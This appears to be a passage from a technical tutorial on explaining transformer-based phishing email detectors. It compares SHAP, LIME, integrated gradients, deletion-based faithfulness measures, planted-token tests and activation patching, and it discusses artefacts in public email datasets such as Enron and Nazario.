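Both sets of numbers are correct. Deleting "today" from this email would lower its score by 0.25, while the word's share is 0.167 when the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.95 is divided among the units. The single-deletion figures can't be used to divide the rise, because they add up to 0.95 and the rise is only 0.85. (The full email's score is also 0.95, but that is a coincidence.) Their sum is too high because an effect that depends on two units being present disappears when either is deleted, so it counts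 twice.

An analyst may also ask a third question, why the email crossed the threshold of 0.5. The engineer can answer it by scoring each version 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley values are then 1 for V and 0 for both T and H, because the verdict depends on V alone. V receives 61 per cent of the total when the calculation uses probabilities, but 53 per cent when it uses the gap between the two raw scores.

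A 200-word email has far too many versions for an exact calculation, so SHAP software estimates the values. One approach samples random orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different kernel. A version that keeps k of n words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The fit must also match the full and blank versions exactly. With three units, versions missing one unit and versions missing two get equal weight, whereas LIME's default kernel favours those missing one. This difference is why SHAP ties "today" with the signature and LIME does not.

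SHAP also needs a way to make a word absent. Deleting it shortens the email and can break the grammar. SHAP's text tools can instead replace it with the mask token that stood for hidden words in BERT's pre-training. This keeps the word's place, but the labelled emails used for fine-tuning contained no masks, so the detector's score for a half-masked email may be a poor guide to how it scores real mail. If masking V, T and H gave a score of 0.30, while deleting them gives 0.10, SHAP would divide 0.65 among them instead of 0.85.

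The scores also depend on how the tokens are grouped. SHAP's PartitionExplainer arranges them in a tree, usually with neighbours together, and divides the credit between large groups first, then within each group. This is much faster because it uses only the orders that keep each group together. Suppose it groups "verify your account" with "today", since they share a sentence, and leaves the signature on its own. Only four of the six orders remain, and the averages become V 0.5125, T 0.1625 and H 0.175. The signature now ranks above "today", the reverse of the single-deletion ranking.

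| Calculation | V | T | H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one unit | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.950 |
| LIME, default kernel | 0.527 | 0.203 | 0.151 | 0.882 |
| Shapley values | 0.517 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.850 |
| Shapley values, V and T grouped | 0.513 | 0.163 | 0.175 | 0.850 |

All four calculations give V by far the highest score, so an analyst can rely on that result for this email. The order of the other two depends on the method.

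*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) used PartitionExplainer to find which features mattered to a DistilBERT detector overall, and LIME to explain selected emails altered to fool it. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.04 per cent on ordinary test emails to about 64 per cent on 275 altered ones. The paper treats its word scores as supporting evidence for diagnosing the model, not as proof of causal reasoning, which seems right given how much the settings can change.

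### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the score's sensitivity to the numbers representing each token, not to the attention weights. Gradients at the email itself can mislead when the detector is very confident. The sensitivity of the phishing probability p to the gap between the raw scores is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A word that was decisive in producing a score of 0.999 could therefore have almost no gradient.

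Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to get round this. The method starts from a blank input, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real email, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the score, x is the email and x′ is the baseline. The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the email. For text, xᵢ is one of the 768 numbers that initially represent a token, and the software adds the 768 results to get one attribution per token. Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the email's score minus the baseline's.

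Take a toy detector whose raw phishing score is 2v + vt, where v is the strength of a request to verify an account and t is the strength of the urgency. The email has v = 1 and t = 1, so it scores 3. Starting from v = 0 and t = 0:

- The sensitivity to v is 2 + t, which rises from 2 to 3 along the path. Its average is 2.5, so v gets 2.5.
- The sensitivity to t is v, which rises from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, so t gets 0.5.

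Suppose the blank token is not quite neutral and has t = 0.5. The baseline still scores 0, but t changes by only half as much, so its attribution falls to 0.25 while v's rises to 2.75. The urgency now looks half as important, even though the email and the detector are unchanged.

No token is known to be neutral for a phishing detector, so developers use a list of zeros, the padding token that fills up short emails, or the mask token as the baseline. A token that matches the baseline token in the same position gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever its effect in the model. The method also assumes that the points along the path are meaningful, but a token that is 40 per cent "verify" and 60 per cent padding doesn't correspond to any text. The invented email's integrated gradients depend on these in-between points, so they can't be calculated from the table of eight scores.

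The software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, the range Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 50 steps take far less computation than LIME's 5,000 runs. If the attributions do not add up to the difference between the two scores, the sum needs more steps. Passing this check shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but not that the baseline was a good one.

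### Word pieces and long emails

LIME usually scores whole words, while integrated gradients scores the model's input tokens. The tokens of one word can get scores with different signs, and someone has to decide whether to add the scores, average them or show them separately. Adding preserves the total, but averaging makes a long word look less important only because the tokenizer split it.

Attackers can exploit the way tokenizers split words. Sajad U P trained a detector on emails with random character changes, such as "o" to "0", which alter how the tokenizer divides a word. "Acc0unt" may become several fragments, each with a small attribution, so a reader who sees only the top five tokens could miss the word.

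LIME's text software also ignores punctuation, and by default it treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. Once the invented email is in lower case, "your" appears twice, in "your mailbox" and "your account", and LIME would give both the same score.

Cutting emails at 512 tokens can also distort LIME's scores. Consider a 600-word email in which every word is one token. The start and end markers take up two tokens, so the detector reads the first 510 words and the last 90 cannot affect its score. But a LIME copy with half the words deleted has 300 left, so the detector reads the whole copy, including any of the last 90 words that remain. LIME can therefore give a high score to a word that the detector never read in the original email. It can also misjudge an early word, because deleting that word can move a later one into the first 510.

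Integrated gradients works on the tokens that remain after the cut, so it gives the last 90 words no score. SHAP also gives them no score if it replaces each missing token with exactly one mask, but not if it deletes words or merges neighbouring masks. The simplest remedy for all three methods is to cut the email first and explain only the part the detector processes. The explanation should also show the analyst where the email was cut.

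### Two explanations of one phishing detector

Uddin and Sarker's paper has two versions. The first, from 2024, uses LIME and a package called Transformers Interpret to explain a DistilBERT detector. It shows the results for two emails that the detector classified as phishing, although they read like advertising. The table gives some of the scores for one of them, which offers cheap software, with the scores for pieces of the same word added together.

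| Word | LIME | Transformers Interpret |
|---|---|---|
| low | 1.760 | 0.770 |
| price | 1.592 | 0.447 |
| software | 1.259 | 0.104 |
| setupmefree | 0.997 | 0.224 |
| com | 0.398 | 0.203 |
| a | 0.066 | −0.212 |
| neonate | −0.127 | 0.173 |

Both methods rank "low" and "price" highest. They differ on the direction of "a" and "neonate" and on how much "software" matters. LIME gives "software" 72 per cent of the top word's score, while Transformers Interpret gives it 13 per cent.

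The other email reads "get a free 6.3 megapixel canon digital camera!" LIME ranks "megapixel" first, then "get" and "free". In Transformers Interpret, the top token is "x", a fragment of "megapixel", with a score of 0.586. Another fragment, "pi", has −0.116. Adding the three fragments with published scores gives "megapixel" 0.651, and the two methods then have the same top three words in the same order. Part of the apparent disagreement therefore came from splitting words into pieces, but the methods still differ on other words. "Digital" gets 0.372 from LIME and 0.021 from Transformers Interpret, and the two give "6" opposite signs.

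By default, Transformers Interpret uses a gradient method, not the attention mechanism reported in the first version. According to its documentation and code, the package runs on Captum, a library of explanation tools for PyTorch models, and computes layer integrated gradients, a form of integrated gradients applied at a chosen layer of the model. Its baseline replaces the words with padding tokens.

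The published numbers also fit a gradient method. Many are negative, which raw attention weights can't be. The squares of the scores for the software email add up to 1.000, as expected if the package divided each attribution by the Euclidean norm of the full list, as it normally does. The rescaled scores no longer satisfy completeness, so a score of 0.770 for "low" doesn't mean that the word raised the phishing probability by 0.770, and it isn't comparable with a score from another email.

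The LIME numbers are also odd, because the positive scores for the software email add up to more than 6. When LIME explains a probability, its attributions are ordinarily well below 1, since a probability can't rise by more than 1. Uddin and Sarker probably gave LIME the model's raw scores instead of probabilities. That is a legitimate choice, but it puts the two columns on different scales, so only their signs and rankings are comparable.

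The first version doesn't measure faithfulness. It reports no test in which the top words disappear from the email and the detector runs again.

Uddin and Sarker published the second version in *Computer Networks* in 2026, with Mahiuddin as a third author. They use RoBERTa, report 98.45 per cent accuracy, and propose LITA (LIME-Transformer Attribution), which combines LIME with Transformers Interpret. In the abstract, they describe the combined explanations as more consistent and user-friendly, and as "mitigating local attribution inconsistencies" between the two tools, but they give no figure for faithfulness.

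### Whether blending settles a disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied cases where explanation methods give conflicting results. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate study, practitioners often resolved disagreements with rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

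On the software email, LIME and Transformers Interpret share two of their top three words, a feature agreement of two thirds. On the camera email, feature agreement is two thirds if the word pieces stay separate and 100 per cent if they are joined. Two emails are far too few to tell how often the tools would agree on a real mail stream.

A blend such as LITA produces one list, so the analyst no longer sees where the two methods conflict. A reasonable argument for blending is that, if the methods' errors are partly random and unrelated, averaging cancels some of them, as it does across several LIME runs. Words that score highly in both are also safer to report than words that score highly in only one.

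Much of the disagreement is systematic, because LIME deletes whole words while integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline, so they measure different things. In the invented email, deleting "today" alone lowers the score by 0.25, and the word's Shapley value is 0.167. Their average, 0.208, is neither the drop in score from deleting "today" nor the word's fair share of the total.

When two methods give a word opposite signs, a plain average takes the sign of the larger score. Suppose an engineer rescales the published LIME scores for the software email so that their squares add up to 1, as the Transformers Interpret scores' squares do, and then averages the two lists. "Neonate" has a rescaled LIME score of −0.04 and a Transformers Interpret score of 0.17, so its average is about 0.06. This calculation doesn't test which sign is right for the detector. LITA may combine the scores in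 a more elaborate way, but no formula that uses only the two lists can determine which sign is right.

So blending hides the disagreement without settling which method was right. A blend might be more faithful than either method, but someone would have to test this on the detector. Until then, it would be more honest to show the analyst the words on which the methods agree and mark the others as uncertain. Sajad U P's system has a similar weakness. It computes all three kinds of attribution but passes only LIME's top words to the model that writes the explanation, so the recipient never learns whether SHAP or integrated gradients picked different words.

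### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software can't remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The paper proves that, for model families as flexible as neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves around a given input.

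The reason is that very different models can have identical attributions. Compare the running detector, A, with another invented detector, B.

| Units present | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| T and H | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| V | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| V and H | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| V and T | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| V, T and H | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both detectors have Shapley values of 0.517 for V, 0.167 for T and 0.167 for H. But deleting "today" from the full email lowers A's score from 0.95 to 0.70 and raises B's from 0.95 to 0.98. An analyst therefore can't tell from the positive Shapley value for "today" whether deleting the word would lower or raise the score.

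The software computed the Shapley values correctly in both cases. Each value averages a word's effect over many versions of the email, so it shouldn't be read as a prediction about any one version. In B, the large effect of "today" in shorter versions outweighs its small negative effect in the full email.

The theorems describe the worst case. SHAP may still do better than chance on a typical phishing detector, and a particular detector may be simple enough for its attributions to predict its behaviour well. The theorems also don't directly cover LIME, because its scores need not add up to the difference between the detector's outputs for the full and blank emails. But LIME has no comparable guarantee of reliability, and its result for the invented email changed with the kernel.

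Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. This often takes little compute for a flagged email. To find out whether the detector would still flag the message without "today", an analyst can delete the word and run the detector again, which takes a fraction of a second and needs no kernel or baseline.

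## Testing whether word scores match what the model used

Researchers can test a single word by deleting it and running the detector again. To evaluate a whole explanation, they delete every word on its list at once. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the measures that Eggen and colleagues used to compare attention with SHAP. It also provided seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support each answer.

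### Removing the listed words, or keeping only those

Let x be the email, r the words that the explanation lists as important, and f the detector's score for the verdict it gave:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the detector relied on the listed words, its score should fall a lot when they are removed (high comprehensiveness) and hardly at all when only they are kept (low sufficiency). The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower number means the words are closer to being enough. Negative comprehensiveness means the detector became more confident after the words were removed.

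The full invented email scores 0.95. The engineer always keeps its first sentence, "Your mailbox is full", so "only these" in the table means these words plus that sentence.

| Words listed | Score without these | Score with only these | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V ("verify your account") | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| T ("today") | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| H ("IT Help Desk") | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
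| V and T | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| V and H | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

V scores better than the signature on both deletion measures, although the attention heatmap had ranked the signature first. They don't settle which unit comes second, because adding "today" to V gives better sufficiency, while adding the signature gives better comprehensiveness. LIME and one version of SHAP had also given conflicting results for these two units.

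A longer list usually does better on both measures, and a list of every word in the email gets a sufficiency of zero, which is a perfect score, so a fair comparison uses lists of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. With three units, an engineer can average over the top one and the top two. The order from attention (H, V, T) then scores 0.45 on both measures, and the order from LIME (V, T, H) scores 0.60 for comprehensiveness and 0.25 for sufficiency.

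These numbers mean little without a baseline, because some detectors lose confidence whichever words are deleted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings of the words. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, a random ranking scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency. Attention scored 0.129 and 0.097, and LIME scored 0.187 and 0.093. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but it has some advantage on this test because it also works by deleting words.

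Someone who only wants good scores on these measures can search directly for sets of words that produce them. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tried this on six text datasets, giving every method the same amount of computation. LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat a random search. Only Parallel Local Search, which the researchers designed themselves, consistently beat it, and it led the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. LIME may therefore score well only because it runs the detector many times.

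### The problem with half an email

The main objection to both measures is that developers fine-tune detectors on whole emails, so an email with words missing is unlike anything in the training data. If half the words are removed and the score drops, the cause could be either the missing evidence or the strangeness of the text.

Hase and colleagues think this common version of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one trained detector, removing the words clearly caused the drop in score. Their own objection is that people expect a word score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on text unlike that data, a model's output depends heavily on accidents such as the random initial values of its weights.

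One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a classification, an engineer replaces the word with the mask token and records the change in the score. The fine-tuning data contained no mask tokens, so the labelled data did not determine the model's score for one, yet every explanation depends on that score. Two phishing detectors trained on the same emails from different random starts could likewise give the same verdicts on real emails but different word scores.

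Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens. The model then learns how much evidence a fragment provides. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while results on the deletion measures changed drastically. This is a good option for a developer who is about to train a detector, but it can't improve the explanations of one already in service, because retraining produces a different detector.

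Another remedy, ROAR, removes the words a method ranks highest in each text of a dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. This evaluates the method across thousands of texts, but not its explanation of a single flagged email. EVAL-X trains a separate model on texts with words removed and uses it to evaluate explanations, but Hase and colleagues point out that this model may not behave like the one being tested.

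An easier precaution is to remove whole phrases or sentences instead of scattered words, though this gives a coarser explanation. All eight versions of the invented email read like something a person might send, so the objection is weaker there. The objection also matters more for small differences than for large ones. A gap of 0.55 to 0.15 between V and the signature probably reflects what the detector relies on, but a gap of 0.02 between two methods could easily come from the way the engineer removed the words.

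### Randomising the detector's weights

A more basic question is whether an explanation depends on the detector's training at all. Researchers who study image classifiers check this by destroying the training, and the same procedure works for email:

1. Explain a set of emails using the trained detector.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, and explain the same emails again.
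3. Do the same to the last attention layer, then the one below it, until every weight is random.
4. After each replacement, compare the new word rankings with the original ones. Repeat everything with several sets of random numbers.

A fully randomised detector retains nothing it learned about phishing. If its explanations still resemble the original ones, the explanation method must be responding to something in the email itself, such as rare or long words.

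Plain attention heatmaps and attention rollout both fail the test when the output layer changes. The detector computes its attention weights before it reaches that layer, so they stay the same even if the verdict reverses. Gradient-weighted attention does change, because its gradients pass through the output layer.

LIME and SHAP can hardly fail the weight-randomization test, because they work only from the detector's scores, and random weights change those scores. So although failing the test can rule a method out, passing is only weak evidence that the method is right. For example, if a bug reversed the sign of every correct attribution, the reversed attributions would change with the weights just as much as the correct ones, and they would pass too.

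### Planting a word the detector must use

Nobody knows in advance which words a real detector relies on, and so nobody can mark an explanation against the right answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got round this by building models for which they did know. For a phishing detector with 10,000 training emails, their procedure would go like this:

1. Invent two tokens that appear in none of the emails, such as "#0" and "#1".
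2. Copy 2,000 random emails and insert one of the tokens at a random place in each. Label every copy with "#1" as phishing and every copy with "#0" as legitimate, whatever the email says.
3. Train one detector on the original emails and another on the originals plus the copies.
4. Test both on new emails that all contain a planted token. The detector trained with the copies should be almost perfect, and the other should do no better than chance.
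5. Run each explanation method on the detector trained with the copies, and count how often the planted token comes top.

Step 4 makes the test convincing. In the BERT experiments, models trained with planted tokens scored at least 99.7 per cent on such texts, while those trained without them scored 50 per cent. Only the planted tokens could have distinguished the classes in these texts, so the models trained with them must have used them. The accuracy of these models on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points.

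Bastings and colleagues also planted harder clues. In one version, the token determined the label only if another special token was present. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on long film reviews, averaging about 200 tokens.

| Method | Single token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
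|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The simplest method performed best. It takes the gradient for each token, squares its 768 numbers, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. When the detector is very confident, the gradients are tiny, but they all shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. The score is always positive, so an engineer can see that a token mattered but not whether it pushed the prediction towards phishing or legitimate.

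Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a padding baseline, the method usually missed a token that decided the label by itself. Transformers Interpret, the package Uddin and Sarker used on their phishing detector, uses a padding baseline by default. Their model was DistilBERT, not BERT, so the failure rate may differ, but this is a good reason to test their gradient scores before trusting them. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 left most of the integrated gradients results unchanged.

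For LIME, replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with mask tokens, and deleting words was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suggest that masks do badly because the model never sees one during fine-tuning, which is an example of the problem Hase and colleagues raised.

A method that finds a planted token may still miss subtler evidence. A detector can base a phishing verdict on tone, the order of the requests or twenty words that each add a little, and the procedure provides no known answer to check a method against in those cases. It also tests the method on a specially trained model, not on the detector in use. The best method may change with the kind of model, so an engineer choosing one for DistilBERT should plant tokens in DistilBERT. On LSTMs, the size of the gradient identified only about half the planted tokens for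 the harder clues. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

### Repeating the explanation after harmless edits

Attackers misspell words to get past filters, and ordinary senders misspell them by accident. If one changed letter turns an explanation upside down, an analyst can't do much with it. A stability test has five steps:

1. Explain the same email twice without changing it. This shows how much the method varies by itself, which matters for LIME because it draws random copies.
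2. Make an edit that leaves the meaning alone, such as a typing error or an extra greeting.
3. Check that the detector's score has barely moved.
4. Explain the edited email, and compare the top words, their order and their signs.
5. Repeat with many emails and many edits, and report the average.

Sajad U P's paper, which first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised, comes closest to such a test on a phishing detector. It is mainly about accuracy. Sajad U P trained DistilBERT in four ways and measured how well each version handled random character changes in the test emails.

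| Characters changed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with character noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 87.8% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 20% | 54.5% | 60.5% | 91.6% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training here means shifting the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the model's error, then training on the shifted versions as well. Character noise means corrupting about a tenth of the characters in 30 per cent of the training emails. Nearly all the benefit came from the character noise. Without it, a detector was less accurate at 20 per cent corruption than one that labelled every email legitimate, which would be right about 61 per cent of the time on this collection.

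The test noise was of the same kind as the training noise, so the table shows resistance to a familiar kind of noise. Sajad U P acknowledges that it doesn't cover paraphrasing or attacks tuned to the detector. On a second collection, mostly spam, accuracy at 20 per cent corruption was 67.6 per cent with ordinary training and 95.7 per cent with both additions. That experiment had its own training split, so it seems to repeat the comparison on new data rather than measure how well a detector trained on the first collection works on the second.

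The comparison of explanations is much smaller, covering one email, a warning about "unauthorized actions linked to your account", and two edited versions of it. One edit dropped "security" and misspelled words such as "account" and "result". The other dropped "unauthorized" and misspelled "account", "confirm" and "service". Sajad U P ran LIME with 1,000 copies, SHAP with 500 evaluations and integrated gradients with 100 steps, on both the ordinary detector and the one with both kinds of extra training. Every version got a phishing score of at least 0.96.

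Sajad U P concludes that the extra training made explanations substantially more stable, but leaves calculating a stability measure for later work. As a rough measure, this table uses the published lists of top ten tokens to show how many of the original ten remained after each edit. Repeated tokens are counted separately, and a misspelling counts as a different token.

| Method | Ordinary detector, "security" dropped | Ordinary detector, "unauthorized" dropped | Robust detector, "security" dropped | Robust detector, "unauthorized" dropped |
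|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| SHAP | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The robust detector has a clear advantage only under integrated gradients. Under LIME, the two detectors kept the same number of tokens overall. Whether scores changed sign supports Sajad U P a little more. In the ordinary detector, integrated gradients gave "failure" a score of 0.138 on the original email and −0.371 after "security" disappeared, and "your" also went from positive to negative. Such reversals were rarer in the robust detector.

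For the robust detector, LIME gave "account" a score of 0.101 in the original email, while the misspellings "acc0unt" and "acount" got −0.078 and −0.077. Sajad U P counts misspelled words that stay influential as a sign of stability, but here the correct spelling pushed the detector towards phishing and the misspellings pushed it away. That is a strange thing for an anti-phishing model to have learned and is worth investigating, though one email can't show whether it is typical.

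The edits also mix two tests. A misspelling doesn't change the meaning, so the explanation should stay roughly the same, but dropping "unauthorized" removes evidence, so a faithful explanation should change.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

A stability test compares explanations only with each other, so a method can pass it even if its explanations have nothing to do with the detector. For example, a method that always highlights the sender's signature would pass any stability test that leaves the signature unchanged. On the invented email, it would highlight "IT Help Desk" every time, even though that phrase has a comprehensiveness of only 0.15, compared with 0.55 for "verify your account".

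An explanation that changes when the email is edited can still be accurate. In Sajad U P's ordinary detector, the LIME score for "your" rose from 0.054 on the original email to 0.411 after the first set of edits, although the phishing score fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. The original email may have contained so many warning signs that the detector could have reached the same verdict without any one of them. After the edits removed "security" and garbled other words, the verdict may have come to depend on "your", and the higher LIME score would then be accurate.

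An engineer can check whether LIME's score for "your" should have changed by deleting the word from both the original and the edited email and comparing how much the model's phishing score falls. If it falls a little for the original and a lot for the edited email, the change in LIME's score was correct. The stability test alone can't distinguish this case from an erratic method.

### Why agreement with people measures plausibility

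People mark the words that would persuade them that an email is phishing, but a detector can reach the same verdict from different words. Comparing an explanation with the words people pick out is therefore not a reliable test of whether it matches what the model used.

In *Evaluating Human and Machine Confidence in Phishing Email Detection*, Jain, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave people and three machine-learning models the same 20 ChatGPT-written emails, half of them phishing. The models were logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest, which, unlike transformers, are simple enough for researchers to read the important words from the trained model. The decision tree and random forest were about as accurate as the majority vote of the human participants.

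The models and people reached their answers using different words. For the phishing emails, their lists of ten top words have no word in common. The models' list includes "account" four times, along with "desk", "bank" and "support", while the people's list includes "verify", "payment", "hours", "funds" and "link". For the legitimate emails, the lists share only "account" and "schedule".

Suppose a method reports that the model relied on "account". The method would look wrong when compared with the words people chose for phishing, even though the model's own importance scores point to "account". A method that highlighted "verify" would score better but could be less faithful to what the model used.

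The study has limits even as an illustration. The trees' importance scores describe the whole training set, so the top word in an email may not be what decided that email's classification. Jain and colleagues also removed links, addresses and numbers before the models processed the text. The 20 emails are a small, artificial sample. A transformer might also match people better or worse.

The same split between the two properties appears in larger datasets. On DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, attention matched the human marks better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where a random order scored 0.259, while LIME scored better on comprehensiveness. But on two of the seven datasets, LIME also matched the human marks best.

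Training a model's attention to match the words people mark can make it a worse guide to the words the model uses. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained sentiment classifiers with a penalty whenever the attention in the top layer differed from the words that people had marked. The attention's agreement with people rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect. But agreement measured with DecompX, an attribution method that traces information through all the layers, hardly changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The researchers conclude that the models satisfied the penalty in the top layer while still using other words in lower layers.

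Holding the penalty close to its minimum and applying it to attention rollout, which covers every layer, could force a real change. DecompX agreement then rose to 76.9, but the F1 score on held-out reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1. So a security company could train a detector until its heatmap shaded exactly the words its analysts would mark, and the detector might still be flagging emails for other reasons. If the training did change those reasons, the detector might detect phishing less accurately.

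Human marks are still useful for judging whether an analyst will find an explanation easy to accept, and a large mismatch between the marks and the word scores is a good reason to look for a corpus artefact.

### Changing the detector's internal states

All of these tests, except the one that scrambles the detector's weights, use only its input text and output score. Another approach changes one part of the computation while the detector is running. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the main technique, activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input.

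For the invented email, an engineer could write a harmless version of the same length by replacing "Verify your account" with "Archive your messages". Suppose this version scores 0.40. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the original email, which scores 0.95, and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run the harmless version, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved output from the original.
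3. Let the rest of the computation continue as normal, and record the score.
4. Repeat for every other head and for the feed-forward network in each layer.

If overwriting one head raises the score from 0.40 to 0.84, that head accounts for 0.44 of the 0.55 difference, or 80 per cent. DistilBERT has 72 heads and six feed-forward networks, so testing each one takes 78 runs, far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000. For bigger models, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster approximation called attribution patching. The same paper applies the full technique to a transformer that classifies sounds, replacing the output of one feed-forward network at a time to find which ones make the model output "vacuum cleaner" instead of "rain".

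Deletion can show that "verify your account" matters, and patching could show where in the network it matters. If patching identifies an attention head, the engineer could then check whether that head also responds to "confirm your login". If it does, the detector has probably learned something broader than a stock phrase. Patching also avoids testing the model on emails with missing text, because both inputs are complete messages. However, it can combine internal states in a way that no real email would, so the earlier objection still partly applies.

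Patching also gives stronger evidence than observing the model's internal states. Researchers often train a small classifier to read a concept, such as urgency, from those states. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that this reveals only a correlation, since the information can be present without affecting the output. But a patching result depends on the pair of inputs, the component and the score that the engineer chose. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to treat the result as evidence that a component contributes under those conditions, not as a full account of how the model works.

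A small search of preprints found no clear example of this test on a phishing or spam detector. The nearest was *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which compares attention heads in a fine-tuned language model on pairs of emails. Each pair is a legitimate email and a copy with one suspicious feature added, such as a generic greeting, an odd link or urgent wording. Some heads changed their attention sharply when the feature was added, and the paper gives them names such as "Suspicious Link Detector" (layer 2, head 15).

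The comparison shows that the link changes this head's output, but the verdict may not depend on that change. To test whether it does, an engineer could run the email with the link, replace the head's output with its output from the clean email, and see whether the phishing score falls.

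## Checking whether the detector learned phishing or the quirks of its training emails

A faithful explanation gives the detector's real reason for flagging an email, which may be a bad one. A detector learns whatever separates phishing from legitimate mail in its training emails. If all the legitimate examples come from one energy company and all the phishing examples from one man's inbox, the detector can score well without learning much about phishing. An engineer has to look at the training emails as well as the explanations to find out whether this has happened.

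### Where the emails come from

Few organisations publish their employees' email, so researchers reuse a few public collections. Much of the legitimate mail comes from Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public through an investigation, as *PEEK* (2024) notes. The Enron collection holds about 500,000 emails from 150 employees, mostly senior executives, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026).

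The best-known phishing collection has an even narrower origin, because Jose Nazario picked the messages by hand from his personal inbox and published them in yearly batches, as *Phishing Codebook* (2024) describes. A third collection, SpamAssassin, contains 4,150 legitimate emails and 1,897 spam emails. Spam is any unwanted bulk mail, and most advertising spam doesn't try to steal a password.

Nazario's collection has no legitimate emails and Enron's has no labelled phishing, so researchers combine collections. The survey *SOK* found that studies using Nazario's emails most often paired them with legitimate mail from SpamAssassin. *SecureNet* (2024) describes a ready-made set that adds legitimate mail from two spam-filtering competitions, TREC and CEAS. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) combined 2,500 Enron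 emails with 2,500 of Nazario's from 2015 to 2024.

Three things other than phishing separate the classes in that last set:

- **Source.** Enron emails contain the names of colleagues, departments and internal systems, while an email to Nazario may contain his name or address. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) also lists malformed characters and leftover HTML as common faults in older collections. If these faults occur mostly in one source, they identify it.
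- **Date.** The Enron emails are from the early 2000s and the phishing emails are at least a decade younger. Any product, company or phrase that appeared in between points to phishing.
- **Topic.** Enron's employees wrote about gas, contracts and meetings. Phishing emails are usually about accounts, payments and deliveries.

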